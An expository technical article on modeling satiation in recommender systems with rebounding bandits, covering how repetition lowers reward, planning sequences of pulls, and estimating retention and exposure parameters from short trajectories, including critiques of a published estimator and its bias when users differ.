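# Learning rewards and satiation dynamics from trajectories, and how estimation error becomes planning error

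## How repetition lowers reward, and what has to be estimated

Satiation is the fall in enjoyment that comes with consuming the same thing repeatedly. A listener who hears a favourite song five times in an afternoon enjoys the fifth play less than the first, and after some days of other music the song is usually welcome again. When a service picks the songs, today's choice therefore changes how much the listener will enjoy tomorrow's. The service rarely knows in advance how much each repeat lowers enjoyment or how quickly the effect wears off, so it estimates both from recorded plays and ratings, then plans a sequence of songs as though the estimates were correct. Errors in the estimates lead to errors in the plan, and the listener may enjoy the songs less than they would have with better estimates.

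The idea of satiation as a stock that fills and drains predates recommender systems. In *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, McAlister (1981) had 36 business students report the soft drinks they consumed over about eleven weeks. In the model, each drink adds to "inventories" of attributes such as sweetness and carbonation, and the inventories decay between drinks, so a student who has recently had many sweet drinks wants something less sweet. McAlister fitted the model to the first 50 days, and it predicted choices in the last 30 days better than a model in which each choice was independent of earlier ones. It did so even with an arbitrary decay rate. The fitting procedure required the rate as an input, and McAlister assumed that half of every inventory survived from one day to the next, for every attribute and every student.

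Economists have modeled satiation with a similar stock. In the model in *Satiation in Discounted Utility* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007), earlier consumption lowers the utility of consuming again soon, and the effect vanishes when the interval is long. Their working paper *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* (2007) gives the update as y(t+1) = γ(y(t) + x(t)), where y is the satiation level, x is the amount consumed and γ is a "satiation retention factor". The model below adds noise to this update.

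Repetition doesn't lower reward for everyone. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, showed people the same 50 comics from five genres, either cycling through the genres or finishing one genre before starting the next. The 45 participants who read comics less than daily rated every genre higher when the genres alternated, by roughly half a point to one and a half points on a nine-point scale. The 33 daily readers rated every genre higher in blocks, so a model in which repetition can only lower reward fits the less frequent readers but gets the sign of the effect wrong for daily readers.

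### The rebounding bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of repeated choice, named after a row of slot machines. Each item is an arm, choosing an item is a pull, and every pull yields a reward, such as a rating. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of pulls and rewards from one uninterrupted interaction. In the classical version, each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, so a system that has found the best arm should keep pulling it. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021) instead let an arm's reward fall with repeated pulls and recover while the arm is not pulled.

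At each of T time steps the system pulls exactly one of K arms. Every arm has its own satiation level s(t), which the system never sees. The level follows

s(t) = γ(s(t−1) + u(t−1)) + z(t−1),

where u equals 1 at a step when the system pulls the arm and 0 otherwise. The retention factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, is the share of satiation that survives one time step. The term z is random noise with a normal distribution and mean zero, independent from step to step, and it stands for incidental influences on the listener's mood. A pull at time t pays

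reward(t) = b − λs(t).

Here b is the base reward, which the arm gives when its satiation is zero. The exposure influence λ ≥ 0 is the reward lost per unit of satiation, and the satiation influence λs(t) is the total reward lost to satiation at time t.

An arm's satiation stays at zero until its first pull, and the noise starts only after that pull. The reward has no separate noise, so the first pull of each arm reveals its base reward b exactly. γ and λ still have to be estimated for every arm. The model also assumes that pulling one arm doesn't affect the others. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limitation, since a diner who has had too much pizza at one restaurant will probably avoid the pizzeria down the road as well. McAlister's inventories allow for such spillovers because they track attributes that several drinks share.

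One of Liu and colleagues' illustrations uses b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5. With these values, the first pull gives an average reward of 3, where averaging removes the noise. The pull adds one unit of satiation, half of which remains at the next step, so an immediate second pull gives 3 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The satiation level before the third pull is 0.5 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75, so the reward is 3 − 3 × 0.75 = 0.75. The next rewards are 0.375 and 0.1875, and they continue towards 0. The drops get smaller because satiation rises towards a ceiling of γ/(1−γ), here 1, at which each step's decay removes exactly what the pull added.

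A fifth pull immediately after the fourth would give a reward of 0.1875. Resting the arm for one step first raises the reward to about 1.59, two steps to 2.30, and three steps to 2.65. The reward recovers quickly at first and then more slowly, approaching 3 without reaching it.

A second illustration in the same paper uses γ = 0.8 and λ = 1.5 with the same base reward. The first repeat now costs less, 1.2 instead of 1.5, and someone who looked only at that figure would think the arm more robust. But satiation lingers. Successive pulls pay 3, 1.8, 0.84 and 0.07, and the average reward keeps falling towards −3. Once the arm has sunk to that floor, the system has to wait 15 steps between pulls before the reward is back within 0.3 of its base; with γ = 0.5 and λ = 3, five steps are enough. (A negative reward is not an error in the model. Since the system must pull some arm at every step, only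 differences between arms matter, and if one of the arms is "recommend nothing" with a reward of 0, a negative reward simply marks an item as worse than silence.)

### Turning a hidden level into a usable record

To plan, the system needs a description of how its choices affect what comes later, usually a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that gives the expected reward of each action in each state, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects the future. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may be a fixed plan, which lists all the pulls in advance, or a feedback policy, which picks the next pull based on the rewards so far. A policy's value is its expected total reward. One can compute it backwards from the last step,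 since the value at any step is the expected reward of the next action plus the expected value of the state that follows.

The satiation levels would be a natural state, but the system cannot observe them. Pulling an arm gives some information about that arm and none about the others, whose levels keep drifting with noise. The problem is therefore a partially observed Markov decision process. Such problems are generally much harder than fully observed ones because the planner has to track a probability distribution over the hidden state.

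Liu and colleagues solve this problem for the rebounding bandit by adapting a method from earlier work on bandits whose arms change even while nobody pulls them. For each arm, the system records x, the satiation influence at the most recent pull, and n, the number of steps since that pull. The value of x is b minus the reward from that pull. When the system pulls an arm, it sets that arm's n to 1 and updates its x. For every other arm already tried, n grows by one and x stays the same. An arm that nobody has pulled has n = 0, and its first pull will give a reward of b.

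The pair is enough to predict the next reward. At the last pull the satiation level was x/λ. The pull added 1, and over n steps the sum shrank by a factor of γ each time, which leaves γⁿ(x/λ + 1) on average. Multiplying by λ gives the expected satiation influence now:

m = γⁿ(x + λ).

The expected reward of pulling the arm is therefore b − m. Earlier pulls don't improve the prediction, because x already includes their effect and the noise since the last pull is independent of everything before it. In the example with γ = 0.5, an arm that gave a reward of 0.375 three steps ago has x = 2.625, so m = 5.625/8, or about 0.70, and the expected reward is 2.30, as before. The actual reward varies around b − m with variance λ²σ²(1 + γ² + … + γ²ⁿ⁻²), where σ² is the variance of the noise in a single step. This variance grows the longer the arm rests.

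Replacing the hidden levels with this record makes the process fully observed, provided the rewards have no noise of their own. If a listener's ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to satiation, b minus the rating no longer equals the satiation influence, and the system must again estimate a hidden state.

### One wrong parameter, two wrong predictions

The expected reward of a pull is b − m. The mean of the next recorded x for that arm is also m, because the new x is by definition the satiation influence at the pull. So γ and λ determine both the reward function and the transitions, and a system that has either parameter wrong will mispredict the reward of the next pull and the state it uses to predict the reward after that.

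Suppose the true values are again b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, and the system has estimated everything correctly except γ, which it puts at 0.6. Before the first pull it forecasts the average rewards of pulling the arm repeatedly. A direct calculation gives:

| Pull | True average reward | Forecast with γ = 0.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
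| 4 | 0.375 | −0.53 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.19 | −0.92 | 1.10 |
| Long run | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The third pull shows both effects. Starting from the correct state, x = 1.5, the wrong γ alone would give a forecast reward of 0.3 instead of the true 0.75, an error of 0.45. The system also overestimates x by 0.3, at 1.8, which, multiplied by 0.6, adds 0.18 to the error. Because satiation decays in the estimated model too, the gap eventually levels off at five times the error in the first repeat.

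If the second pull of an arm comes two steps after the first, the forecast is off by 0.33, slightly more than for an immediate repeat, because the wrong γ is now squared. The error shrinks with longer gaps, to about 0.14 after five steps.

Unlike a fixed plan, a system that observes the rewards can correct half of this. At the second pull, it uses the observed reward to record the true x, whatever it had forecast, but it still uses the wrong γ to look ahead from there.

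Errors in the two parameters can also cancel out. With γ = 0.6 and λ = 2.5, the forecast for an immediate second pull is 1.5, which is correct because that reward depends on γ and λ only through their product. The error appears at the third pull, where the forecast is 0.6 but the true reward is 0.75. The two pairs of values could not be distinguished from data containing only first repeats at a single spacing, however many listeners the data covered.

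### When a wrong estimate costs something

Estimation error is the difference between an estimated quantity, such as a parameter, reward or transition, and its true value. It measures how badly the model describes the user, which is separate from how much the user loses when a planner relies on that model. The standard practice is to plan as if the estimated model were exactly true, which is called certainty equivalence. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) defines the resulting planning loss as the difference in value between the truly optimal policy and the policy that is optimal in the estimated model, with both evaluated in the true environment.

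Jiang and colleagues discount later rewards and take the worst case over starting states. For the rebounding bandit it is simpler to add up rewards over the T steps from a fresh start. Let V(π) be the true value of policy π, and let π̂ be the policy that looks best under the estimates, among some stated class of policies. Then

planning loss = max V(π) − V(π̂),

with the maximum over the same class. The class matters, because the best feedback policy is worth at least as much as the best fixed plan. A fixed plan can have no planning loss among fixed plans and still fall short of what a system that reacts to rewards could earn. Planning loss also leaves out whatever the system gave up while it was collecting data. Regret, which counts reward lost over the whole interaction against a stated benchmark, includes that cost.

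A large estimation error does not always reduce reward. Liu and colleagues prove that when all arms share the same b, λ and γ and there is no noise, pulling them in a fixed cycle is optimal for any horizon. This holds for any shared values, so a system that knows only that the arms are alike loses no reward even if its estimate of γ is badly wrong.

Where arms differ, the loss depends on whether the error changes a decision. Suppose one pull remains, and the choice is between the arm from the table, pulled once on the previous step, and a second arm that always yields the same reward. The first arm would actually yield 1.5 on average, but the system, with its γ of 0.6, predicts 1.2. If the second arm yields 1, the system still chooses the first arm and loses nothing. If the second arm yields 1.4, the system switches to it and loses 0.1. The forecast error is 0.3 in both cases, which is also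 the most this error could reduce the expected reward on a single last pull. Over a longer horizon the loss is harder to calculate, because a wrong pull also changes the satiation that affects later pulls.

### Many short visits or one long session

Liu and colleagues consider two ways of gathering the data, which suit different services and need different estimators. In the multiple-trajectory setting, users interact with the system only briefly after they log in. This produces many short records, each starting without satiation, and more visits provide more data. In the single-trajectory setting, one user stays for a long time, as with automated music playlists. All the data come from one unbroken record, so collecting more requires a longer session.

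Independent short visits are statistically convenient because noise in one visit doesn't affect the next, but they rest on two assumptions about people. The first is that satiation is gone by the start of each visit. *Desire over Time* (Redden, 2015) describes mixed evidence for this. People who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no satiation, while people who had heard the chorus of a favourite song 20 times showed little recovery even three weeks later. A music service that treated each login as a fresh start would underestimate the base reward for such listeners because of leftover satiation, and would then measure every later drop from that low estimate.

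The second assumption matters when the visits come from different users, because the system can pool the visits only if those users share the same γ and λ. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022) gives some reason to doubt that they do. It distinguishes people whose enjoyment stays flat under repetition, people whose enjoyment declines steadily and people whose enjoyment drops early and fast, and it finds that a person's type is fairly stable across stimuli and over time. Pooled estimates could therefore describe an average listener who resembles few actual listeners.

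A long session with one listener avoids the pooling problem, and the stability of individual profiles suggests that what the system learns will stay useful for a while. But the observations are not independent, because the satiation that affects one reward carries over to the next. The system also cannot start again, so any satiation it causes while experimenting remains when it begins to act on its estimates. The listener also has to hear whatever the system plays during the experiment.

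## Choosing a sequence when the parameters are known

The planner takes each arm's base reward, exposure influence and retention factor and returns a sequence of pulls. In practice, these parameters are estimates. When the planner has the true values, any reward it loses comes from the planning itself, so it makes sense to measure that loss before introducing estimation error.

Liu and colleagues mostly use fixed plans. A fixed plan does not change in response to the noise in satiation, and that noise averages to zero, so the plan's expected total reward is the same as it would be without noise. This expected reward depends only on the parameters and the order of the pulls.

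### The integer program

Let u_k(t) equal 1 if the plan pulls arm k at step t, and 0 otherwise. A pull of arm k at an earlier step i still contributes γ_k^(t−i) to the arm's satiation at step t. The planning problem is therefore to choose the values of u that maximize

Σ_k Σ_t u_k(t) × [b_k − λ_k Σ_{i<t} γ_k^(t−i) u_k(i)],

with exactly one pull at each step.

The total reward expands to the sum of the base rewards of all pulls, minus a penalty of λγ^d for every pair of pulls of the same arm d steps apart. With λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 for adjacent pulls and 0.75 for pulls two steps apart. Three pulls of the same arm in a row contain two adjacent pairs and one pair two steps apart, so their total penalty is 3.75.

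A penalty applies only if the plan includes both pulls in a pair, so the objective contains products of two decision variables, u_k(i) and u_k(t). The value of a pull depends on all the other pulls of that arm, so the planner cannot score the steps one by one. With five arms and 30 steps, there are about 9 × 10²⁰ possible sequences.

Liu and colleagues also give an equivalent program without products. It replaces each product of two u's with a new variable z, also 0 or 1, that can be no larger than either u and no smaller than their sum minus 1, which forces z to equal the product. By a direct count, this adds 2,175 variables for five arms and 30 steps, and 24,750 for 100 steps.

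Solvers usually begin by allowing fractional values, which gives an upper limit on the reward, and then split the problem into cases until every value is whole. Besides having many variables, this problem has a fractional version that is a poor guide to the whole-valued one. If the plan makes half a pull of each of two arms at every step, the sum of the two halves minus 1 is 0, so every z can be 0 and all the satiation penalties disappear.

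### When the best next pull is a mistake

The greedy policy pulls the arm with the highest expected reward at the current step. It accounts for penalties from earlier pulls, but not for the penalties this pull will impose on later ones.

Liu and colleagues give an example with two arms, both with λ = 1. Arm 2's base reward is higher than arm 1's by (γ₂ − γ₂^T)/(1 − γ₂), which is arm 2's satiation at step T if it has been pulled at every earlier step. The greedy policy therefore pulls arm 2 through step T−1, and the two arms tie at step T. Pulling arm 1 at step T−1 and arm 2 at step T would be better by γ₂ − γ₂^(T−1), because arm 2 would have a step to recover. With T = 4, γ₂ = 0.5 and b₁ = 1, the base reward of arm 2 is 1.875. Greedy earns 1.875, 1.375, 1.125 and 1, for a total of 5.375, while the other plan earns 1.875, 1.375, 1 and 1.5, for a total of 5.75.

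The gain in this example stays below 1 at any horizon, but greedy can also lose reward at a steady rate. Take the arm from the first section, with b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, and a second arm that always gives a reward of 1.4. Greedy soon alternates between them, because after one step of rest the first arm's reward is about 2, which is more than 1.4. The average is 1.70 per step. Resting the first arm for two steps between pulls raises its reward to 2.57 and the average to 1.79. Over 100 steps, greedy loses about 9 units of reward.

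Ann, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory*, prove a similar result for a model in which rewards depend on a fixed number of recent actions. Even with full knowledge of the parameters, a greedy policy can lose reward in proportion to T, whether repetition lowers or raises reward.

### Identical arms

When all the arms share the same b, λ and γ, the greedy policy is optimal because it produces the fixed cycle described earlier. Once each arm has had one pull, the least satiated arm is always the one that has gone longest without a pull.

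Liu and colleagues prove by an exchange argument that no sequence earns more than the greedy one. Suppose an optimal plan is not always greedy, and consider its last non-greedy step, where it pulls arm 1 although another arm, arm 2, has the lowest satiation. Since the plan is greedy from then on, it pulls arm 2 next. Let s₁ and s₂ be the satiation levels of the two arms before these pulls. Swapping the pulls raises the reward over the two steps by λ(1 − γ)(s₁ − s₂), which is positive.

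After the swap, arm 1 carries γ(1 − γ) more satiation than it would have, and arm 2 carries γ(1 − γ) less. If the rest of the plan pulls arm 2 earlier and at least as often, it benefits from the change and can stay as it is. If the rest favors arm 1, the proof replaces every later pull of arm 1 with a pull of arm 2 and vice versa, which works only because the arms are identical. If the plan favors first one arm and then the other, the proof switches between keeping the plan and exchanging the arms at points when both arms have been pulled equally often since the swap. In each case the new plan earns more than the one assumed to be optimal, which is a contradiction.

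The planner therefore doesn't need the parameter values, but only if all arms have the same λ, γ and base reward. In the four-step example above, greedy would still be suboptimal if the two arms had the same λ and γ and differed only in base reward.

The theorem allows the best schedule for a single item to be uneven. *Ads that Stick* (Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues, 2025) studies when to show one advertisement a given number of times within a fixed period. Its penalty has the same form, decaying exponentially with the time between each pair of showings. When the penalty fades quickly, the best schedule is nearly even. When it fades slowly, more of the showings move to the very beginning and end of the period, where they have neighbors on only one side. The paper's algorithm finds nearly optimal times in little more than linear time because it schedules only one item, while a recommender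 must also choose among several items at each step.

### Planning one window at a time

For arms that differ, Liu and colleagues use w-lookahead planning. The planner finds the sequence of pulls with the highest total reward over the next w steps, given all the pulls so far. The system carries out the whole sequence before planning the next w steps. A window of w = 1 gives the greedy policy, and w = T gives the full integer program. Liu and colleagues also mention replanning w steps ahead after every pull, but they choose the first version, which needs less computation.

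For the two-arm example above, a direct calculation gives these long-run results:

| Window | Steps between pulls of the first arm | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 2 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 2, 2 and 4, repeating | 1.75 |

The longest window is not the best, because satiation left at the end of a window doesn't count against that window's total. From w = 2 upwards, every window in the long run therefore ends with a pull of the first arm, regardless of the effect on the next window. This happens to produce the best regular spacing with w = 3, but not with w = 4.

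The planner has the exact parameters in all four cases, so the losses come entirely from limited search. More data about the listener would not reduce them. (A short planning horizon can also limit the damage from a wrong model, as Jiang and colleagues found, but with exact parameters its only advantage is speed.)

Liu and colleagues prove that w-lookahead planning loses at most

⌈T/w⌉ × λγ(1 − γ^(T−w)) / (1 − γ)²

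compared with the best fixed plan. Here λ and γ are the largest values among the arms, and ⌈T/w⌉ is the number of windows, rounded up.

The proof starts from the best plan and replaces it with the lookahead plan one window at a time. Within each window, the lookahead plan does at least as well, since it maximizes the reward of that window from the same starting point. Any loss comes later, from the satiation the window leaves behind. An arm's satiation lies between 0 and γ/(1−γ), so the satiation levels under the two plans can differ by at most γ/(1−γ) on any arm. Each unit of extra satiation lowers the reward by λ when the system pulls that arm. The difference shrinks by a factor of γ at every step, so even if the system pulled the arm at every remaining step, the total loss would be at most λγ/(1−γ) times (1 − γ^(T−w))/(1−γ). The proof then multiplies this amount by the number of windows,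 although it needs one term fewer because no steps follow the last window.

When w = T, the exponent T−w is 0 and so is the bound, which is correct because the planner then solves the whole problem. With windows of about √T steps, the bound grows in proportion to √T, so the bound on the loss per step shrinks as the horizon grows.

### What the computation costs

Liu and colleagues tested the planners on five arms, using the true parameters. The retention factors ranged from 0.5 to 0.8, the exposure influences from 1 to 3 and the base rewards from 2 to 10. The commercial solver Gurobi took 1,610 seconds to find the best fixed plan for T = 30. It finished within 2 seconds for each window length from 1 to 15, and the resulting plans earned a similar reward.

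For T = 100, the solver did not find a provably optimal plan in 24 hours, even with 50 processing threads instead of 10. Its best plan was worth 491.3, and it proved only that no plan could be worth more than 555.3, which is 13% higher. Windows of 1 to 15 steps took less than 40 seconds each, and Liu and colleagues again report similar rewards. But the comparison for T = 100 is with a plan that may fall well short of the optimum, and both tests use the same five arms.

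The theoretical bound is too loose to show that short windows work well here, so the evidence for that comes from the experiment. With λ = 3 and γ = 0.8, the bound allows a loss of about 60 per window. For T = 100 and w = 15 there are seven windows, so the total is about 420, most of what any plan could earn. For w = 10 it is about 600, more than the solver's upper limit on the total reward. The bound is loose because it assumes the largest possible difference in satiation after every window, on an arm that the best plan then pulls at every remaining step.

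### Other ways to shorten the search

A planner can also search for one good block of pulls and repeat it. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, analyze this approach in a related model, where each reward depends on the current action and on a hidden state that past actions have shaped. The effect of a past action fades by a factor of about ρ per step. They use blocks of m + L steps, and choose the block by the rewards of its last L steps, taking only the previous m actions into account. Repeating the best such block loses at most

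2TR × [ρ^m + m/(m + L)]

compared with the best fixed plan, where R limits the total effect of all past actions on a single reward. The first term is the cost of ignoring actions more than m steps back. The second is the share of steps at the start of each block, which the choice of block leaves out. If m grows like log T and L roughly like √T, the loss grows roughly like √T, about as fast as the bound for lookahead planning with windows of √T steps. The planner has to solve only one block, but it does not adjust the later blocks to the satiation that has actually built up.

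In another satiation model, an optimal plan for two arms eventually repeats, but an optimal plan for three arms may not, according to *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021). The best repeating plan still comes close to the best average reward, and the shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the cycle's length. But finding that plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

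For arms whose payoffs recharge while they rest, *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (2022) gives an approximate planning algorithm guaranteed to earn at least 63% of the optimum on average over long horizons, up from the best earlier guarantee of 25%. In the hidden-state model that Hwang and colleagues use, finding the best fixed plan is NP-hard. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2025) first solves an easier problem that replaces the yes-or-no choices with vectors, then randomly rounds the solution to obtain a plan. For horizons of 5 to 16 steps, short enough to check every sequence, the plans came very close to the optimum. A simpler method that repeatedly flips individual choices fell further behind as the horizon grew.

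## Estimating the parameters from many short trajectories

The planners in the previous section use the true values of γ and λ. Liu and colleagues show how to estimate both from many short visits, each starting without satiation. The method treats each arm separately and needs at least three pulls of the arm per visit. Below, n is the number of visits.

### From recorded rewards to γ and λ

Suppose the system pulls the arm every m steps during each visit, so that m = 1 means consecutive pulls. As before, the first reward gives b, and b minus each later reward is the satiation influence x at that pull. From one pull to the next,

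x(j+1) = a·x(j) + d + noise, where a = γ^m and d = λγ^m.

The noise has mean zero and variance v², the variance given in the first section for a pull m steps after the last one. The task is therefore to fit a line with slope a and intercept d.

The intercept d is easy to estimate. Satiation is zero at the first pull, so x(1) = 0 and x(2) is d plus noise. The average of x(2) over all visits estimates d, and with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most v√(2 log(2/δ)/n).

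To estimate the slope, Liu and colleagues subtract one visit's record from another's. Both records contain the same d, which cancels, so the difference y follows y(j+1) = a·y(j) + noise, with twice the noise variance. They then apply least squares to the last transition of each pair of visits. If every visit has J + 1 pulls, the estimate is

â = Σ y(J)·y(J+1) / Σ y(J)²,

where the sums run over the pairs. The estimate of γ is the m-th root of |â|, and the estimate of λ is |d̂/â|, where d̂ is the estimate of d.

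The paper pairs visit i with visit 2i, which looks like a slip in the indexing. Visit 2 appears in both (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the differences are not independent, although the error bound requires them to be. With 100 visits, 25 appear twice and 25 never appear. I calculate that this pairing raises the variance of â by about a quarter in large samples. Pairing visit 2i − 1 with visit 2i uses every visit once and makes the differences independent.

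### Why independent visits make the proof short

The bound on the error in â comes from Matni and Tu (2019), in *A Tutorial on Concentration Bounds for System Identification*. With N = n/2 independent pairs, the error is

â − a = Σ y(J)·w / Σ y(J)²,

where w is the noise in the last transition. Each pair contributes one term to each sum, and the terms from different pairs are independent, so it is possible to bound the two sums separately.

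The denominator is a sum of squared normal variables. Large deviations of such a sum are exponentially unlikely, and once N is at least 32 log(2/δ), the sum falls below half its expected value with probability at most δ/2. In the numerator, w arises after y(J), so their product averages zero. Except with probability δ/2, the numerator is at most 2√(N log(4/δ)) times the standard deviations of y(J) and w. Dividing the second bound by the first gives, for n ≥ 64 log(2/δ) and with probability at least 1 − δ,

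|â − a| ≤ 4√(2 log(4/δ) / (nS)), with S = 1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(J−2)).

Liu and colleagues continue the sum S up to a^(2J). Since y(1) = 0, the variance of y(J) contains only the terms shown here, and S is 1 for visits with three pulls. The correction raises the bound by at most a factor of √3.

This argument fails for one long trajectory, because its terms depend on one another.

The noise variance does not appear in the bound because the differences between visits consist entirely of noise, so less noise also means less signal in y. A very regular listener is therefore no easier to learn about from these differences than an erratic one.

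If â is positive, the error in γ is at most the error in a divided by γ^(m−1), and the error in λ is at most the sum of the error in d and λ times the error in a, divided by â. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n. To cover K arms at once, the proof allows each arm a failure probability of δ/2K, which requires n ≥ 64 log(4K/δ), slightly more than the condition in the paper. At 95% confidence, one arm needs 237 visits and five arms need 384.

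These minimums are too small for a useful guarantee. With γ = 0.5, consecutive pulls and three pulls per visit, the error bound at 237 visits is 0.77, even though γ must lie between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes about 14,000 visits, but by a large-sample approximation, about 770 are enough to achieve this 95% of the time. The bound shows how quickly the error shrinks but greatly overstates how much data a service needs.

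### What the last transition leaves out

Matni and Tu use only the last transition of each trajectory to simplify the proof, a choice they call "both impractical and data-inefficient". Later theory shows that discarding the other transitions is unnecessary. *Learning from many trajectories* (Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) studies linear least squares on all the data from many independent trajectories. Once there are enough trajectories relative to the number of variables, the error behaves as if every example were independent, even if the trajectories are short.

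*Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends such results beyond least squares. The analysis starts from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply data distinguish one parameter value from another. The information in a trajectory is the sum of what each step adds, given the steps before it. If the later steps remain informative, the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories times their length. A proof that treats each trajectory as a single data point gives an error bound that depends only on the number of trajectories.

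For satiation, the pairing loses even more information than leaving transitions unused does. The subtraction removes d, but it also removes the average path of x, which rises quickly and then levels off in a way that depends on γ. The following calculation uses 100 visits with 11 consecutive pulls each, γ = 0.5, λ = 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. The errors are large-sample standard deviations.

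| Data used for the slope | Typical error in γ | Typical error in λ |
|---|---|---|
| Paired visits, last transition | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Paired visits, all transitions | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| All transitions, no pairing | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The first two rows estimate d from the second pulls, as Liu and colleagues do. The last row fits the slope and intercept together by ordinary least squares. The paired estimator using only the last transition would need more than 150 times as many visits to match the least-squares fit's accuracy for γ. This advantage depends on the noise being small compared with the effect of a pull.

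The paired estimator measures d much more accurately than a, so with consecutive pulls its estimate of the product γλ is nearly right, but its separate estimates of γ and λ are both off. An estimate of γ = 0.6 tends to come with an estimate of λ = 2.5, the misleading combination from the first section.

### The cost of spacing out the pulls

A system that explores five arms could cycle through them, so that m = 5. Liu and colleagues correctly state that the errors still shrink as 1/√n with any fixed spacing, but the constant factor can become very large. For γ = 0.5 and m = 5, dividing by γ^(m−1) multiplies the bound on the error in γ by 16.

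This overstates how much the error grows for γ itself. The proof writes the error in a as the error in γ times a sum of m terms, from γ̂^(m−1) to γ^(m−1), where γ̂ is the estimate of γ, and then keeps only the last term. When γ̂ is close to γ, all m terms are nearly equal, so the error in γ is about the error in a divided by mγ^(m−1). The error therefore grows by a factor of 3.2 instead of 16.

The error in λ does grow by the factor of 16, because the estimate of λ divides by â. The true a falls from 0.5 with consecutive pulls to 0.031 with m = 5, so the same absolute error in a is 16 times as large relative to a. With three pulls per visit and the noise level above, the paired estimator needs about 800 visits to bring the typical error in λ down to 10% if the pulls are consecutive, and about 200,000 if m = 5.

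In smaller samples the estimates can be meaningless. With 100 visits, the typical error in a is about 0.14, more than four times its true value, and â is negative about 40% of the time. The error bounds for γ and λ assume that â is positive, but the estimation formulas take absolute values, so they return plausible numbers even when it is negative. For example, an â of −0.07 gives an estimate of 0.59 for γ.

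Spacing pulls a few steps apart can help when satiation fades slowly. For γ = 0.8, satiation decays little in a single step, so the decay is easier to measure from pulls four or five steps apart. At that spacing the divisor mγ^(m−1) is about 2, so the paired estimator's error in γ is about half what it would be with consecutive pulls. The error in λ still grows, because a is smaller.

Cycling doesn't provide more data, either, but it loses less reward during exploration. A visit of 15 steps can include three pulls of each of five fresh arms, whether the learner pulls each arm three times in a row or cycles through them. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 3, satiation penalties total 3.75 units per arm for three consecutive pulls and 0.19 for three pulls spaced five steps apart.

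Alternating between two arms at a time, which Liu and colleagues also mention, is a compromise. It loses 1.69 units per arm. The paired estimator's error in γ is about the same as with consecutive pulls, but its error in λ doubles.

### When the visits come from different people

So far, every visit has had the same γ and λ. Suppose instead that half the visitors have γ = 0.4 and half have γ = 0.6, all with λ = 3 and the same noise as before. With three consecutive pulls per visit, the paired estimator then converges to 1.25, by direct calculation. This is well above the average γ of 0.5 and outside the range the model allows. Ordinary least squares on all transitions does better, but it converges to 0.62, which is still higher than any visitor's γ.

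The estimates are too high because d no longer cancels when the two visits in a pair come from different types of people. The visitor with the larger drop at the second pull usually also has the larger drop at the third, partly because they satiate more in general. The regression counts this lasting difference between people as satiation that lingers within each person.

Longer visits make the bias worse. With 11 pulls per visit, least squares on all transitions gives γ = 0.78 and λ = 1.13. Under these values, an immediate repeat would lower the reward by 0.88, but the true drop is 1.2 for half the visitors and 1.8 for the rest. The estimates fit neither group, and more visits only make them converge more tightly on the wrong values.

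Economists know this problem from panel data, which follow many individuals over time. According to *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026), models with random differences between individuals work well when the predictors are not past outcomes. But when the past outcome is a predictor, ignoring those differences makes the estimates inconsistent, meaning that they don't approach the truth as data accumulate. Satiation falls under the second case because each x predicts the next.

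In *Heterogeneous Autoregressions in Short T Panel Data Models*, Pesaran and Yang (2023) analyze short records in which each individual has a different coefficient. They prove that standard estimators assuming a common coefficient remain biased no matter how many individuals the data include. They also estimate how strongly American workers' earnings persist from year to year. Two standard methods give about 0.3 and 0.9, while a method that allows for individual differences gives averages between 0.57 and 0.73.

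In their simulations, this method estimates the average coefficient well even with moderate samples. Estimating the spread of coefficients across people takes much more data, and with 100 people and five periods the estimated variance is often negative. A music service couldn't apply the method directly, because the method assumes that each process has been running for a long time, and a visit that starts without satiation violates that assumption.

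The usual checks on estimation error would not reveal the problem. Matni and Tu describe the bootstrap, which simulates new data from the estimated parameters, repeats the estimation and uses the resulting errors to measure uncertainty. But every simulated visitor has the same parameters, so the measured uncertainty would be low even though the estimate is wrong. Repeat visits by the same people are more informative. In the example, x(2) varies twice as much across all visits as it does across one person's visits.

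### Pooling without assuming that everyone is alike

A service that shows everyone the same fixed plan doesn't need individual parameters. The expected reward for a randomly chosen visitor depends on the average of b and, for each gap of d steps between two pulls, on the average penalty λγ^d. The service can estimate these averages from consecutive pulls in fresh visits. The average of x(2) estimates the penalty for a gap of one step, and the average increase from x(2) to x(3) estimates the penalty for a gap of two. In the example, the average penalties for gaps of one, two and three steps are 1.5, 0.78 and 0.42. The ratio between successive penalties changes, so no single pair of γ and λ reproduces all of them. Each gap therefore needs its own estimate, and these averages don't reveal any one person's parameters.

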